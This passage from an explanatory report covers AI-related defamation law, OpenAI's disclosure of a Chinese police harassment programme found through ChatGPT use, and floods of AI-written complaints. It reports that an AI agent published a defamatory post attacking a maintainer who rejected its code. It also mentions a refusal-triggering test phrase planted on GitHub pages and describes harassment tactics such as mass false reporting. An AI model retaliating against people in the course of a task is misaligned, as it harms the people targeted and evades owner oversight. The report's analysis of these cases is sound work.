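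Benj Edwards, one of the two authors, took responsibility. According to 404 Media, he said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had accidentally presented a ChatGPT paraphrase of the blog as a direct quotation. Ars Technica withdrew the article and apologised to Shambaugh. The invented sentences were fairly sensible and did Shambaugh no obvious harm, but they would have stayed on a respected website if he hadn't noticed them.

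Shambaugh saw the correction as a sign that journalism still works, because readers knew whom to blame and the people responsible had reputations to protect. Nobody was accountable in this way for the agent's post. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* was also less careful than it could have been, presenting the agent's full autonomy as fact days before the agent's owner had said anything.

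When he tried to see how chatbots would interpret the story, the conversation often stopped, which he blamed on safety filters. Two commenters instead blamed a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue, which they said people had posted all over Rathbun's GitHub pages.

### Defamation, opinion and satire

Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but he doesn't appear to have sued. In the United States, a person suing for defamation generally has to show that someone made a false statement of fact about them to others, that the statement harmed their reputation, and that the publisher was at fault.

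How much fault a defamation plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended the rule to public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it let states apply a lower standard to private individuals, as long as the standard requires some fault, and most states chose negligence. The Court reasoned that private people have less access to the media to answer a lie and haven't invited public attention.

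Shambaugh would probably count as a private individual. Publishing code under his own name doesn't make him famous. A defendant might argue that he had entered a public debate about AI contributions, which could make him a public figure for that debate alone. Courts usually look at the target's position before the attack, so his later blog posts and interviews shouldn't count against him.

Proving a false statement of fact would be harder. The law protects opinions, but adding "I think" to a claim does not automatically protect it. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false fact that a court could check. "Shambaugh is prejudiced against AI" is almost certainly protected, because the agent explained what he had done and readers could form their own view. "It's insecurity" is a guess about his feelings that nobody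 could verify. Shambaugh would have a much stronger case if the agent had written that he took money from a rival project to block the agent's code. The claims he calls hallucinated might also be factual claims that a court could check, depending on what they were.

The law protects satire for the related reason that sensible readers don't take it as fact. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a pornographic magazine's fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. The jury found that nobody could reasonably believe it and rejected his libel claim, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure can't avoid the limits of defamation law by suing for emotional distress instead, and must still show that the publication contains a false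 statement of fact made with actual malice. Otherwise, a jury that disliked a political cartoon could punish the cartoonist for being cruel.

Falwell was a national figure, and the law gives private people more protection against cruelty. A defamation claim over the tenant's dragon poem would still fail, but a nightly series of such poems could break harassment law, which doesn't require a false statement. The rule on satire doesn't protect Rathbun's post because it presented its accusations seriously.

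### Who could be liable

An agent can't be sued or pay damages, so a victim has to sue a person or company behind it, most obviously the owner. Rathbun's owner gave a program the means to publish, told it not to ask before responding and didn't read what it wrote. A private individual could argue that this was negligent, like letting an unsupervised trainee print whatever he liked in a newspaper. A public figure would have to prove actual malice, which would be hard because an owner who never read the post didn't know it was false. Failing to check is usually not enough, unless the owner had good reason to expect lies.

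The model's developer is a more remote target for a lawsuit. The best-known American decision is *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters also failed to show that the journalist had believed it.

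OpenAI won on other grounds too. The court found neither negligence nor actual malice, and Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). He had also never asked OpenAI to correct the answer, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can get punitive damages.

Only part of this reasoning would apply to Shambaugh's case. ChatGPT gave its answer to one sceptical professional who could check it against the original complaint, whereas anyone who followed the link could read Rathbun's post, and some readers clearly believed it. But Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual", and much of the attention it brought him was sympathetic, so he might have as much trouble as Walters in showing damage.

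Later rulings have been less favourable to developers, but none concerns an agent like Rathbun. In July 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over what Google's AI had produced about him. The ruling did not decide whether Google defamed him.

A Munich court went further in a preliminary ruling the same year. Google's AI search summaries had wrongly connected two local publishers with scams (UTS, 2026). Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the sources. The court rejected this, partly because the cited sources didn't support the claims, and treated the summaries as Google's own new statements. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results*, the company faces fines of up to $285,000 if it repeats the claims. Security Management reports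 that the court also held that such summaries have no free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them. Google said it would appeal.

The Munich reasoning would fit Grok's posts about Stancil better than Rathbun's about Shambaugh, although German law wouldn't govern either dispute. Google and xAI generated the text with their own models and published it on their own services. The companies whose models Rathbun used only supplied text to a customer, whose software posted it elsewhere. Those companies could reasonably say they neither chose the subject nor saw the result.

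GitHub hosted both the code and the agent's website but didn't write Rathbun's post, so it is probably the safest of the three. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for material that someone else created. The protection may be weaker when the service's own AI helps create the material. In *Bouck*, a case involving AI-generated advertising, a court let claims against a social media platform proceed on that theory. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling came at an early stage and doesn't bind other courts.

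GitHub's terms allow automated accounts as long as the account holder takes responsibility for what the account does. But The Register found that GitHub doesn't specify whether the account holder must have a working public email address or reply to complaints. Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to make GitHub hand over its records, but that would have cost money, and the records might have led only to a throwaway email account.

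Shambaugh wants new rules that would identify AI agents, make owners liable for them and let victims trace the owners. Publicly identifying all owners would also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a programmer whose agent reports security flaws in an employer's product. A platform could avoid most of this problem by checking the owner's identity privately and revealing it only under a court order. An owner could still avoid the check by moving the agent's blog to their own website, but the target's colleagues would be less likely to see an accusation there.

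## A Chinese police harassment programme seen through ChatGPT

OpenAI discovered a Chinese harassment programme through a single ChatGPT account. The programme appears to have had hundreds of staff, a catalogue of methods and regular progress reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published on 25 February, links the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

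The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit the progress reports on "cyber special operations", the user's name for covert online campaigns against the Chinese government's critics at home and abroad, often combined with in-person pressure. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, compares the account to a diary. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers had already found another group of operators, in June 2025, using the chatbot to describe their work for their bosses.

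CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* reports that there is evidence of only one ChatGPT account at the agency. The public therefore knows the programme mainly through one insider's descriptions, some of which OpenAI could compare with public posts.

### The plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

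The plan had six parts. Operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi, attack her position on immigration, stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, direct anger at American tariffs and post positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia. For the immigration part, the user suggested using email accounts to pose as foreign residents and complain to Japanese politicians.

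Much of this would be ordinary political criticism if it came from Japanese voters. Takaichi sought public office, and people may call her far-right or blame her for high prices. The plan was abusive because people working for a foreign police force would pretend to be Japanese residents. The tenant's forty invented reviewers involved the same kind of deception. ChatGPT didn't have to check any facts to recognise it, because the user had described it in the request.

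ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the plan's six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

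OpenAI could check this because the report listed hashtags. One of them, which means "right-wing symbiont", had appeared in small numbers since late October on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese website for artists. Accounts posted it with memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of tariffs on Japanese farmers. In November, accounts posted the same memes with a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel used both versions, which suggests the operators had corrected their wording.

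Hardly anyone saw the campaign. By 28 November, none of the videos OpenAI found on that channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Most of the posts on X had no likes, replies or reposts. The surviving posts are probably only part of it, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Takaichi later won an election by a landslide, as Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* notes.

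### How the operators went after individual critics

The status reports mention more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. Many targeted Chinese dissidents abroad, who have far less protection than a prime minister.

One target was Jie Lijian. According to the user, operators made a false obituary and photographs of a gravestone, then posted them online in large numbers. The aim was evidently to distress him and the people who knew him, since he could easily prove he was alive.

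The operators took a more elaborate approach to Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X. They claimed that they posted abusive replies to him until he argued back, then filed thousands of reports saying his replies broke X's rules. They hoped X's automated systems would restrict his account. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts with his name and picture, so that people searching for him would find a fake.

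This kind of false reporting uses a platform's protection against harassment to harass someone. A moderator who sees only Hui's angry reply may think he is the abuser, especially after thousands of complaints. The platform would need to check who started the argument and whether the complaints came from related accounts. According to the user, operators backed other false reports with AI-generated "screenshots".

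Another target ran a pro-Taiwan account on X. The user described a campaign against them that included hostile comments from more than 50 fake accounts, terrorist images sent in private messages, and false reports. To the target, this would have looked like a pile-on by strangers, but the status reports described it as the planned work of one organisation.

The operators also claimed to have built a website exposing sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, to put psychological pressure on them. They called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", implying that the people on it were traitors. In another smear, operators invented claims connecting three dissidents to a sex scandal. One of the three had already been accused of sexual abuse, which may have made the false claims about the other two easier to believe.

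Some of the reported tactics took place offline. The user wrote that operators had disguised themselves as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. Someone whose right to stay depends on those officials could find such a warning more frightening than insults on X. The user also cited a Chinese security official's account of operators sending fake US county court documents to a social media platform to try to get content removed. The operators had not completed the attempt, but the official thought it showed potential.

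Inside China, police have powers that online harassers lack. The user described how officers arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Officers might also make false accusations about a suspect to their employer or landlord. In one case, the user said, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photos of the posters as though local people had put them up.

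### Which claims OpenAI could match to public evidence

OpenAI found online activity resembling several of the user's claims. A match shows that something happened, but usually not who did it.

| Claim in the status reports | What OpenAI found | What still rests on the user's word |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | The rare hashtag, with matching memes, on several platforms | The approach to Japanese influencers |
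| False death of Jie Lijian | Voice of America's 2023 report on the rumours; an obituary from an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" | That the programme's operators spread them |
| Suppression of Hui Bo on X | A restriction on his account in November 2025; look-alikes in the search results | The thousands of reports, and that they caused the restriction |
| Fake dissident accounts on Bluesky | Five resembling Hui, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches resembling other critics | Who created them |
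| Website exposing dissidents | A site with the same unusual name, which OpenAI had already linked to a Chinese operation in 2024 | The pressure it put on the people named |
| Smear about a sex scandal | Posts naming the same three people together on many sites | That the programme's operators wrote them |
| Fake immigration officials, forged court papers and posters near relatives' homes | No matching evidence | The whole account |

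The Takaichi hashtag is the strongest match. It was so obscure that someone outside the campaign would hardly have known about it, and the user mentioned it within days of its first appearance. The false obituary is weaker evidence because Voice of America had already reported the rumours in October 2023, so an official could have taken credit for someone else's work.

OpenAI also found an X account that connects some of the campaigns. In November 2025 the account posted five tweets with the Takaichi hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", who had quoted a study by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted Li and the group and accused them of spying. The ChatGPT user had described operations against both.

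Older investigations make the unconfirmed claims more plausible. In August 2023 Meta attributed Spamouflage, the Chinese operation behind the website, to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. That year the US Department of Justice also accused Chinese officers of harassing critics through fake accounts, breaking into their livestreams and doxxing a dissident. But neither investigation shows that anyone posed as an immigration official. The user also had a motive to exaggerate, because people write status reports partly to impress their superiors.

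### Few viewers, but real pressure on the targets

According to the user's figures, the organisation was very large but got little public attention. One report claimed that 300 operators in the user's province worked on influence operations, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports described thousands of accounts, millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands of posts on more than 300 foreign platforms.

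In one update, the user recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. The figure is fairly believable because it makes the unit look bad. Some of those posts may have owed their shares to the operation's own accounts.

The reported effects on individuals are much greater. The user wrote that harassment had led dissidents to lose followers, post less or give up entirely, and that platforms had taken down some of their accounts. OpenAI couldn't verify these claims but argued against dismissing them, given the physical and psychological harassment described alongside them.

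The difference makes sense because harassment doesn't need a large audience. A campaign to turn Japanese voters against Takaichi fails if nobody reads it, but a terrorist image sent to one critic achieves its purpose once that critic opens it. A false report works if the platform believes it. In OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, calls this "the weaponization of platform governance" and argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure of such operations.

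She proposes judging them by institutional capacity instead, meaning their staff, accounts and routines. This is a useful measure of how much a government invests in harassment, but not of how much harm results. A department with 300 operators could still waste most of its time, as the YouTube videos with four views suggest. Counting the targets who stopped speaking would be a better measure, though that data is much harder to collect.

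The people OpenAI could check, Li, Hui and the pro-Taiwan user, all had accounts that were still active at the end of November 2025. They are unrepresentative, because someone who gave up years ago is harder to find and less likely to be named in a report. When a critic stops posting, outsiders can rarely tell whether the reason was online abuse, a police visit to the critic's parents or exhaustion.

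Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, write that the harm also reaches members of a diaspora who are not targets themselves. Those who fear being watched may censor themselves, and they no longer feel safe in exile. Harrison and Wisniak add that victims often risk more harm by reporting what happened to them, so the known cases are incomplete. The *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which represents Li's side, says OpenAI's findings confirm what dissidents had experienced for years.

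### What the refusal achieved

ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, and the memes and posts that OpenAI found do not appear to come from its models. But the campaign against Takaichi was still under way within about two weeks. The user had already worked out all six parts of the plan, so the refusal denied the user only ChatGPT's improvements to it.

Those improvements might have mattered a little. A good chatbot would probably have flagged the first hashtag as awkward Japanese. But it could not have supplied a large following, and OpenAI's evidence from other operations suggests that follower count affects a post's reach more than the use of AI does.

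When one developer's model refuses, a user can move to another, which researchers call displacement. According to Axios, the Takaichi campaign probably used Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI says only, in its report, that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. An account on Pixiv labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but the label doesn't identify the model. The operators had hundreds of staff, so they could also have written the plan and many of the posts themselves.

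The programme could use other models besides ChatGPT, if the user's reports are accurate. They mention using AI, mostly open-weight models on local machines, for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. In one monthly report, the user claimed teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI's safeguards don't apply to such models, and a police force can easily afford the computers to run them.

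A refusal may do more to stop an individual harasser than a police official. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cruel letter in anger may give up or calm down when it declines, whereas an official running a campaign has colleagues, a budget and a deadline, and is more likely to continue without it. Developers still have good reason to refuse the official. Helping would mean advising a police force on how to deceive another country's voters, and the developers' models may give better advice than those the police can run locally.

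### Why the model edited the reports

Planning a campaign is a very different task for a model from polishing a report on it. Helping with the plan meant contributing ideas for future deception, whereas the report described things people had already done and the user wanted clearer sentences. OpenAI's exception for user-supplied text generally allows such editing.

A dissident may need to translate a leaked police document of this kind, and a journalist may want to summarise one. A model that refused to work on any text describing harassment couldn't help either of them, and the official could still correct the grammar himself or use a local model.

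Editing reports of past abuse can still do harm, because a status report helps a manager decide which tactics to repeat and which teams to fund. When the user wrote that a tactic had driven someone off a platform, ChatGPT's tidier wording may have made the claim more persuasive to superiors.

A model could consider the writer's attitude to the harassment as well as the topic. Victims usually describe harassment as a wrong, while these reports described it as work to be continued. That clue is useful but unreliable, because a journalist might paste in a leaked document written by an official. The best evidence in this case was that the same user had asked for help planning the Takaichi campaign about two weeks before supplying the report. A model with access to both conversations could reasonably have declined to help further, without treating every description of harassment as suspicious.

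### What account monitoring revealed

The model declined the forbidden request in October, but the campaign went ahead. OpenAI's investigators learned this by comparing the request with the user's later activity. The refusal alone would have looked like a success, and a refusal test would have given it full marks.

OpenAI also used details from the status reports to search outside ChatGPT. The hashtag led to accounts on several platforms, and one of these accounts had also attacked Li. The name of the "exhibition hall" led to a website that OpenAI had first exposed in May 2024. None of the posts found this way appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so a search of ChatGPT's output would have missed them.

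If ChatGPT had refused to edit the first status report, the user would probably have stopped sending them, and OpenAI would have learned much less. That doesn't justify having models help harassers in order to collect evidence. OpenAI receives the text whether or not the model edits it, and even one refused report would have been a strong reason to investigate the account.

The discovery came too late for most of the targets. The obituary had spread in 2023, and Hui's imitators had joined Bluesky in 2024. OpenAI banned the account, so the user could no longer edit with ChatGPT, but the programme kept its staff and other tools. Publishing the findings may have helped the targets more than the ban did, because they could now cite them to a platform as evidence that suspicious accounts criticising them might belong to a police operation.

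### China's response and the limits of OpenAI's account

China denied the allegations without discussing the details. On 26 February, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told reporters that she was "not familiar with what you mentioned" and saw no basis for the accusation, according to Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. The next day she called the claims completely groundless, according to Jiji Press's *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). The ministry's official English transcripts, including *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* (2026), leave out both exchanges.

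A denial from the accused government proves little, but OpenAI isn't a neutral source either. It competes with Chinese AI companies and presents its work as "democratic AI". After NPR covered earlier OpenAI findings in June 2025, *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticised the story for relying entirely on an OpenAI employee and the company's own reports, which let OpenAI cast itself as the good guy. News stories on the February case also rely mostly on OpenAI's report and its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo.

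The criticism applies most strongly to facts that only OpenAI can see. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it connected the user to law enforcement, and it has described the status reports without releasing them in full. Outsiders can check the hashtag, the obituary account and the dates of the Bluesky profiles, so they can be fairly confident that someone ran coordinated campaigns against these people. They can be somewhat less confident about the size and organisation of the programme behind the campaigns.

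### Later findings

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of accounts doing similar work, both probably from China. One group seems to have belonged to a social media team at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. This suggests that officials may pay contractors to carry out some harassment, as well as having police do it.

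The team asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for short comments insulting him. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The accounts' users also tried to harass other Chinese political commentators, and again used ChatGPT to polish work reports. They asked it to write code to automate social media logins, extract usernames and arrange data for spreadsheets. Without context about what the usernames are for, such tasks look like ordinary office work.

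Refusals were less effective against the other group, whose members used language typical of China's public security system. They used ChatGPT to generate large batches of short Chinese comments, including some designed to harass dissidents, and often requested a fixed number in a casual tone. They also asked ChatGPT to design a system to watch "key persons" on social media. It gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the two groups got little or no response.

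These operators used an American model even though they could have used Chinese ones, and OpenAI could not determine why. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English, or the staff preferred it. Some harassers keep returning to a service that can refuse their requests and identify them instead of switching to another, so monitoring such services remains worthwhile.

Other developers have the same problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers influence and surveillance operations that used Claude. The users included people linked to the governments of China, Iran and Mali, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Anthropic's threat intelligence lead, Jacob Klein, said in TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper but doesn't change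 whom governments target.

That fits the February case, in which much of the reported harassment did not require AI. The campaign about Jie's death took place in 2023, before DeepSeek-R1 existed, and officers can put up posters without a language model. But AI's role may be growing. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reported in May that AI-powered harassment of dissidents and human rights defenders had noticeably increased in recent months. Its main example was fake sexual images and videos, especially of women, rather than text.

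Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital threats, responded to Anthropic's findings by advising AI companies to notify affected people, preserve evidence, and improve detection and refusal, according to the summary in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). Notification would be especially useful against the method reportedly used on Hui. If he had known that operators were trying to provoke him into breaking X's rules, he could have saved their messages without replying.

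## AI-written complaints in large numbers

The Chinese police programme filed false complaints to silence its critics, but most people who complain with a chatbot's help are real people who believe someone has wronged them. Their letters are usually lawful, but those who have to answer them may find the volume exhausting and sometimes frightening.

### Parents' complaints to schools

A school in England has to investigate a formal complaint, and a dissatisfied parent can then take it to a panel of governors and to the Department for Education. Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn* describes a Norwich headteacher who received a four-page complaint accusing the school of breaching human rights, the morning after a teacher put tape over a child's verruca before gymnastics. She spent hours on it and found nothing of substance. A deputy head in Kent received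 58 pages about exams and couldn't work out what the parent wanted.

Some of these complaints single out an employee. One parent demanded severe consequences for a staff member who had given a child a cold packed lunch instead of a hot meal. John Walker, a lawyer who advises schools, told Schools Week that he had seen "masses" of threats of legal action against individual staff, and that the threatened action was not relevant in any of them.

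Schools generally know who these parents are, so false identity is rarely the problem. The number of complaints is modest in some places. One trust, a charity that runs several schools, received 13 in a year, most of them AI-generated, though its headteachers dealt with more. But Lawrence Foley, who runs a trust with ten schools, told the education magazine Tes that it was getting five or six a week. *Why are schools getting more complaints than ever?* (Peirson-Hagger, 2026) quotes a Cheshire headteacher who had more complaints reach a governors' panel in six to twelve months than in the previous ten years.

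In March 2026 the law firm Browne Jacobson surveyed leaders responsible for more than 1,000 English schools (*School leaders navigate SEND reform*, 2026). Forty-five per cent had noticed more complaints that seemed to involve AI, and 23% said complaints had led to staff resignations (Solicitors Journal, *Parental complaints contributing to staff turnover*). However, the resignation figure covers every kind of parental complaint, and the firm sells legal advice to schools. In an American survey, only 6% of educators were certain they had received an AI-written complaint (Prothero, *Schools Are Fielding Complaints Generated by AI. How You Can Tell*, 2025). It is hard to be certain because recipients mostly guess from a letter's length, bullet points and stock phrases.

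Nearly all the school leaders who spoke to Schools Week said that AI-generated complaints were not upheld. Schools and their governors make most of those decisions themselves, which makes this weaker evidence that the complaints were unfounded. Antonia Spinks, who runs another trust, said that behind the inflamed language there was often a family struggling with the cost of living or with support for a child's special needs.

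### Objections to planning applications

Anyone in Britain can object to a planning application. Planners must consider every objection, according to *Are we consulting with people* by the RTPI, the planners' professional institute. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, created an AI tool called Objector after spending hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. For £45, it scans an application and writes objections based on planning policy, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. It can also write a speech for the planning committee.

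A resident who buys and signs such a letter is a real person with a real interest in what happens next door. There doesn't seem to be a public count of AI-written objections, and the published complaints are about planners' workload, not attacks on individual planners. In Haycock (2026), *AI In Planning Casework*, a planning lawyer describes submissions that are extremely long and contain factual errors, and says that neighbours who would once have signed one letter now submit many similar ones. The extra letters gain them little, because a hundred poor arguments carry less weight than one good one, but someone still has to read them all.

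Aldo d'Aponte, the chief executive of a property company, pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven from neighbours who did not exist, as Murray reports in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*. The court gave him a 12-month conditional discharge, meaning no further punishment unless he reoffends in that time, and ordered him to pay £111 in total. That is about the price of two and a half Objector letters, so the conviction itself is probably the main deterrent.

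### Comments to a Californian air regulator

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives at most a handful of comments on an agenda item, but more than 20,000 emails opposing this plan arrived through a campaign platform called CiviClick, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but didn't say who had paid for it.

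The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three might have forgotten.

Five replies are too few to show how many of the emails were genuine. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of senders who would disown their emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, since someone who discovers an email they never wrote has more reason to reply. Clevinger says the campaign contacted over half a million people, so 20,000 genuine messages would need a response rate of about 4%, which is not absurd.

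It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of these letters. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing letters but denies using it here. This hardly matters for the people whose names appeared without permission, because the public record attributes a fake opinion to them either way.

The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, but the board also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against the plan, as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* notes. The emails went to officials making a public decision, and the published accounts don't mention abuse of any of them, so the possible wrong here is deception rather than harassment.

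A real sender can also end up signing an opinion they don't hold. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, a film researcher describes using a campaign website to thank California's attorney general for opposing Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The site drafted an email in the researcher's name that asked the attorney general to drop his opposition and included an invented memory of struggling to find work. The site's founder says that it helps people tell real stories. Senders can review the draft, but someone in a hurry could easily send it without doing so.

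### What the rules on persistent complainants require

Institutions dealt with persistent complainants long before chatbots. Their rules rely mainly on the history between the two sides.

The Department for Education's guidance lets a school stop replying to a parent who keeps making substantially the same points, once the school has taken every reasonable step and explained its position and the parent's options. The school's case is stronger if the parent abuses or threatens staff, or seems to want to cause disruption. Being difficult or asking complicated questions is not enough reason to stop replying.

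Freedom of information law has a similar exception, which lets English public bodies refuse vexatious requests for documents. In *Dransfield*, the leading case, a tribunal considered the burden on the public body, the requester's motive, the value of the request and any distress to staff. The exception applies to the request rather than the person, so someone who has sent fifty pointless requests can still get an answer to a sensible one. The regulator published guidance on AI in May 2026. According to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), the guidance treats AI-drafted requests as ordinary requests but allows refusals in some cases, such as repeated near-identical requests or organised campaigns.

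Courts demand more evidence because their orders restrict access to justice. An English judge can make a civil restraint order against someone who persistently brings claims that are totally without merit, and that person then needs permission to bring new ones. A California court can declare someone a vexatious litigant for losing five cases, excluding small claims, in seven years without a lawyer. A first lawsuit can't meet either test, no matter how much a chatbot has padded it.

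Chatbots make these rules harder to apply. A parent can use one to write ten differently worded letters about the same cold lunch, and staff may have to read them all to find that they make the same points. The rules are also written for a single person who complains repeatedly. If a hundred parents each send one long complaint about unrelated matters, the school has a serious workload problem, but this is not harassment, because no parent is persistent and together they are not engaged in a course of conduct.

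For organised campaigns, the schools guidance suggests sending a standard reply or publishing one response. The office of the MP Graeme Downie went further and decided to stop answering messages from "click to write to your MP" campaigns, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, and British ombudsmen have begun to limit the length of complaints.

### Telling a complaint from an abuse of the process

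As with the tenant's letters about his deposit, it matters here whether the sender is honest about who they are, has a real grievance, writes to someone who can deal with it, and keeps the volume in proportion to the grievance.

| Case | Honest identity | Real grievance | Proper recipient | Proportionate volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 pages to a school about exams | Yes | Possibly, but hard to find | Yes | Probably not |
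| One Objector letter signed by a neighbour | Yes | Depends on the building | Yes | Yes |
| Letters against Heaven | No | D'Aponte may have had one of his own | Yes | No, since one man posed as several |
| Emails to the air regulator | Disputed | Higher costs, for those who did object | Yes | Depends on how many people agreed |

The best way to separate these cases is to ask whether the complaints are honest about who is making them, as with the tenant's forty reviews. If 20,000 residents had agreed to the emails sent in their names, the regulator should have treated the campaign as a large petition.

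The recipient test would matter more if a parent went outside the official process, for instance by sending the accusation about the cold lunch to the employee's neighbours. Proportion also applies to what the letter demands. A parent may reasonably ask for a hot lunch and an apology, but a series of letters demanding that the school dismiss the same employee could become harassment, even if each letter is polite.

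California's governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. It also excludes AI systems from the "persons" entitled to request records or comment at meetings. People may still use AI for their own messages if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation".

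Two civil liberties groups, the First Amendment Coalition and Oakland Privacy, opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). They argued that officials have no clear way to tell who used AI, and that questioning people about it could discourage them from taking part. They said a journalist might have a good reason to exceed "ordinary participation" by sending the same request to every agency in the state. They also pointed out that agencies could already narrow or refuse burdensome requests.

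The committee amended the bill to protect people who use AI to take part, but AI use is still hard to prove. The law lets agencies use the detection tools that another Californian law requires AI companies to provide. Those tools cover audio, images and video, so they won't help much with an email. The ban on impersonation applies only if someone used AI, and the organisers of both Californian air-quality campaigns deny that anyone did. A general ban on submitting comments in someone's name without permission would avoid the dispute over whether AI was used.

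### Who gains and who pays

Carolyn Ellis-Gage runs a special school in Norwich where many parents have very low literacy. She told Schools Week that AI had been "quite enabling" for these parents, who often struggle to follow a complaints procedure and set out their concerns. She said this difficulty doesn't make their concerns any less worthy. Wealthier parents could always pay a solicitor to write an intimidating letter, and schools had to answer it.

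Participation in planning decisions was already unequal before AI. Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners* cites a study of 115 Californian cities in which people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than the average resident. AI could help other residents be heard, but homeowners can also use it, for example by buying a letter from Objector.

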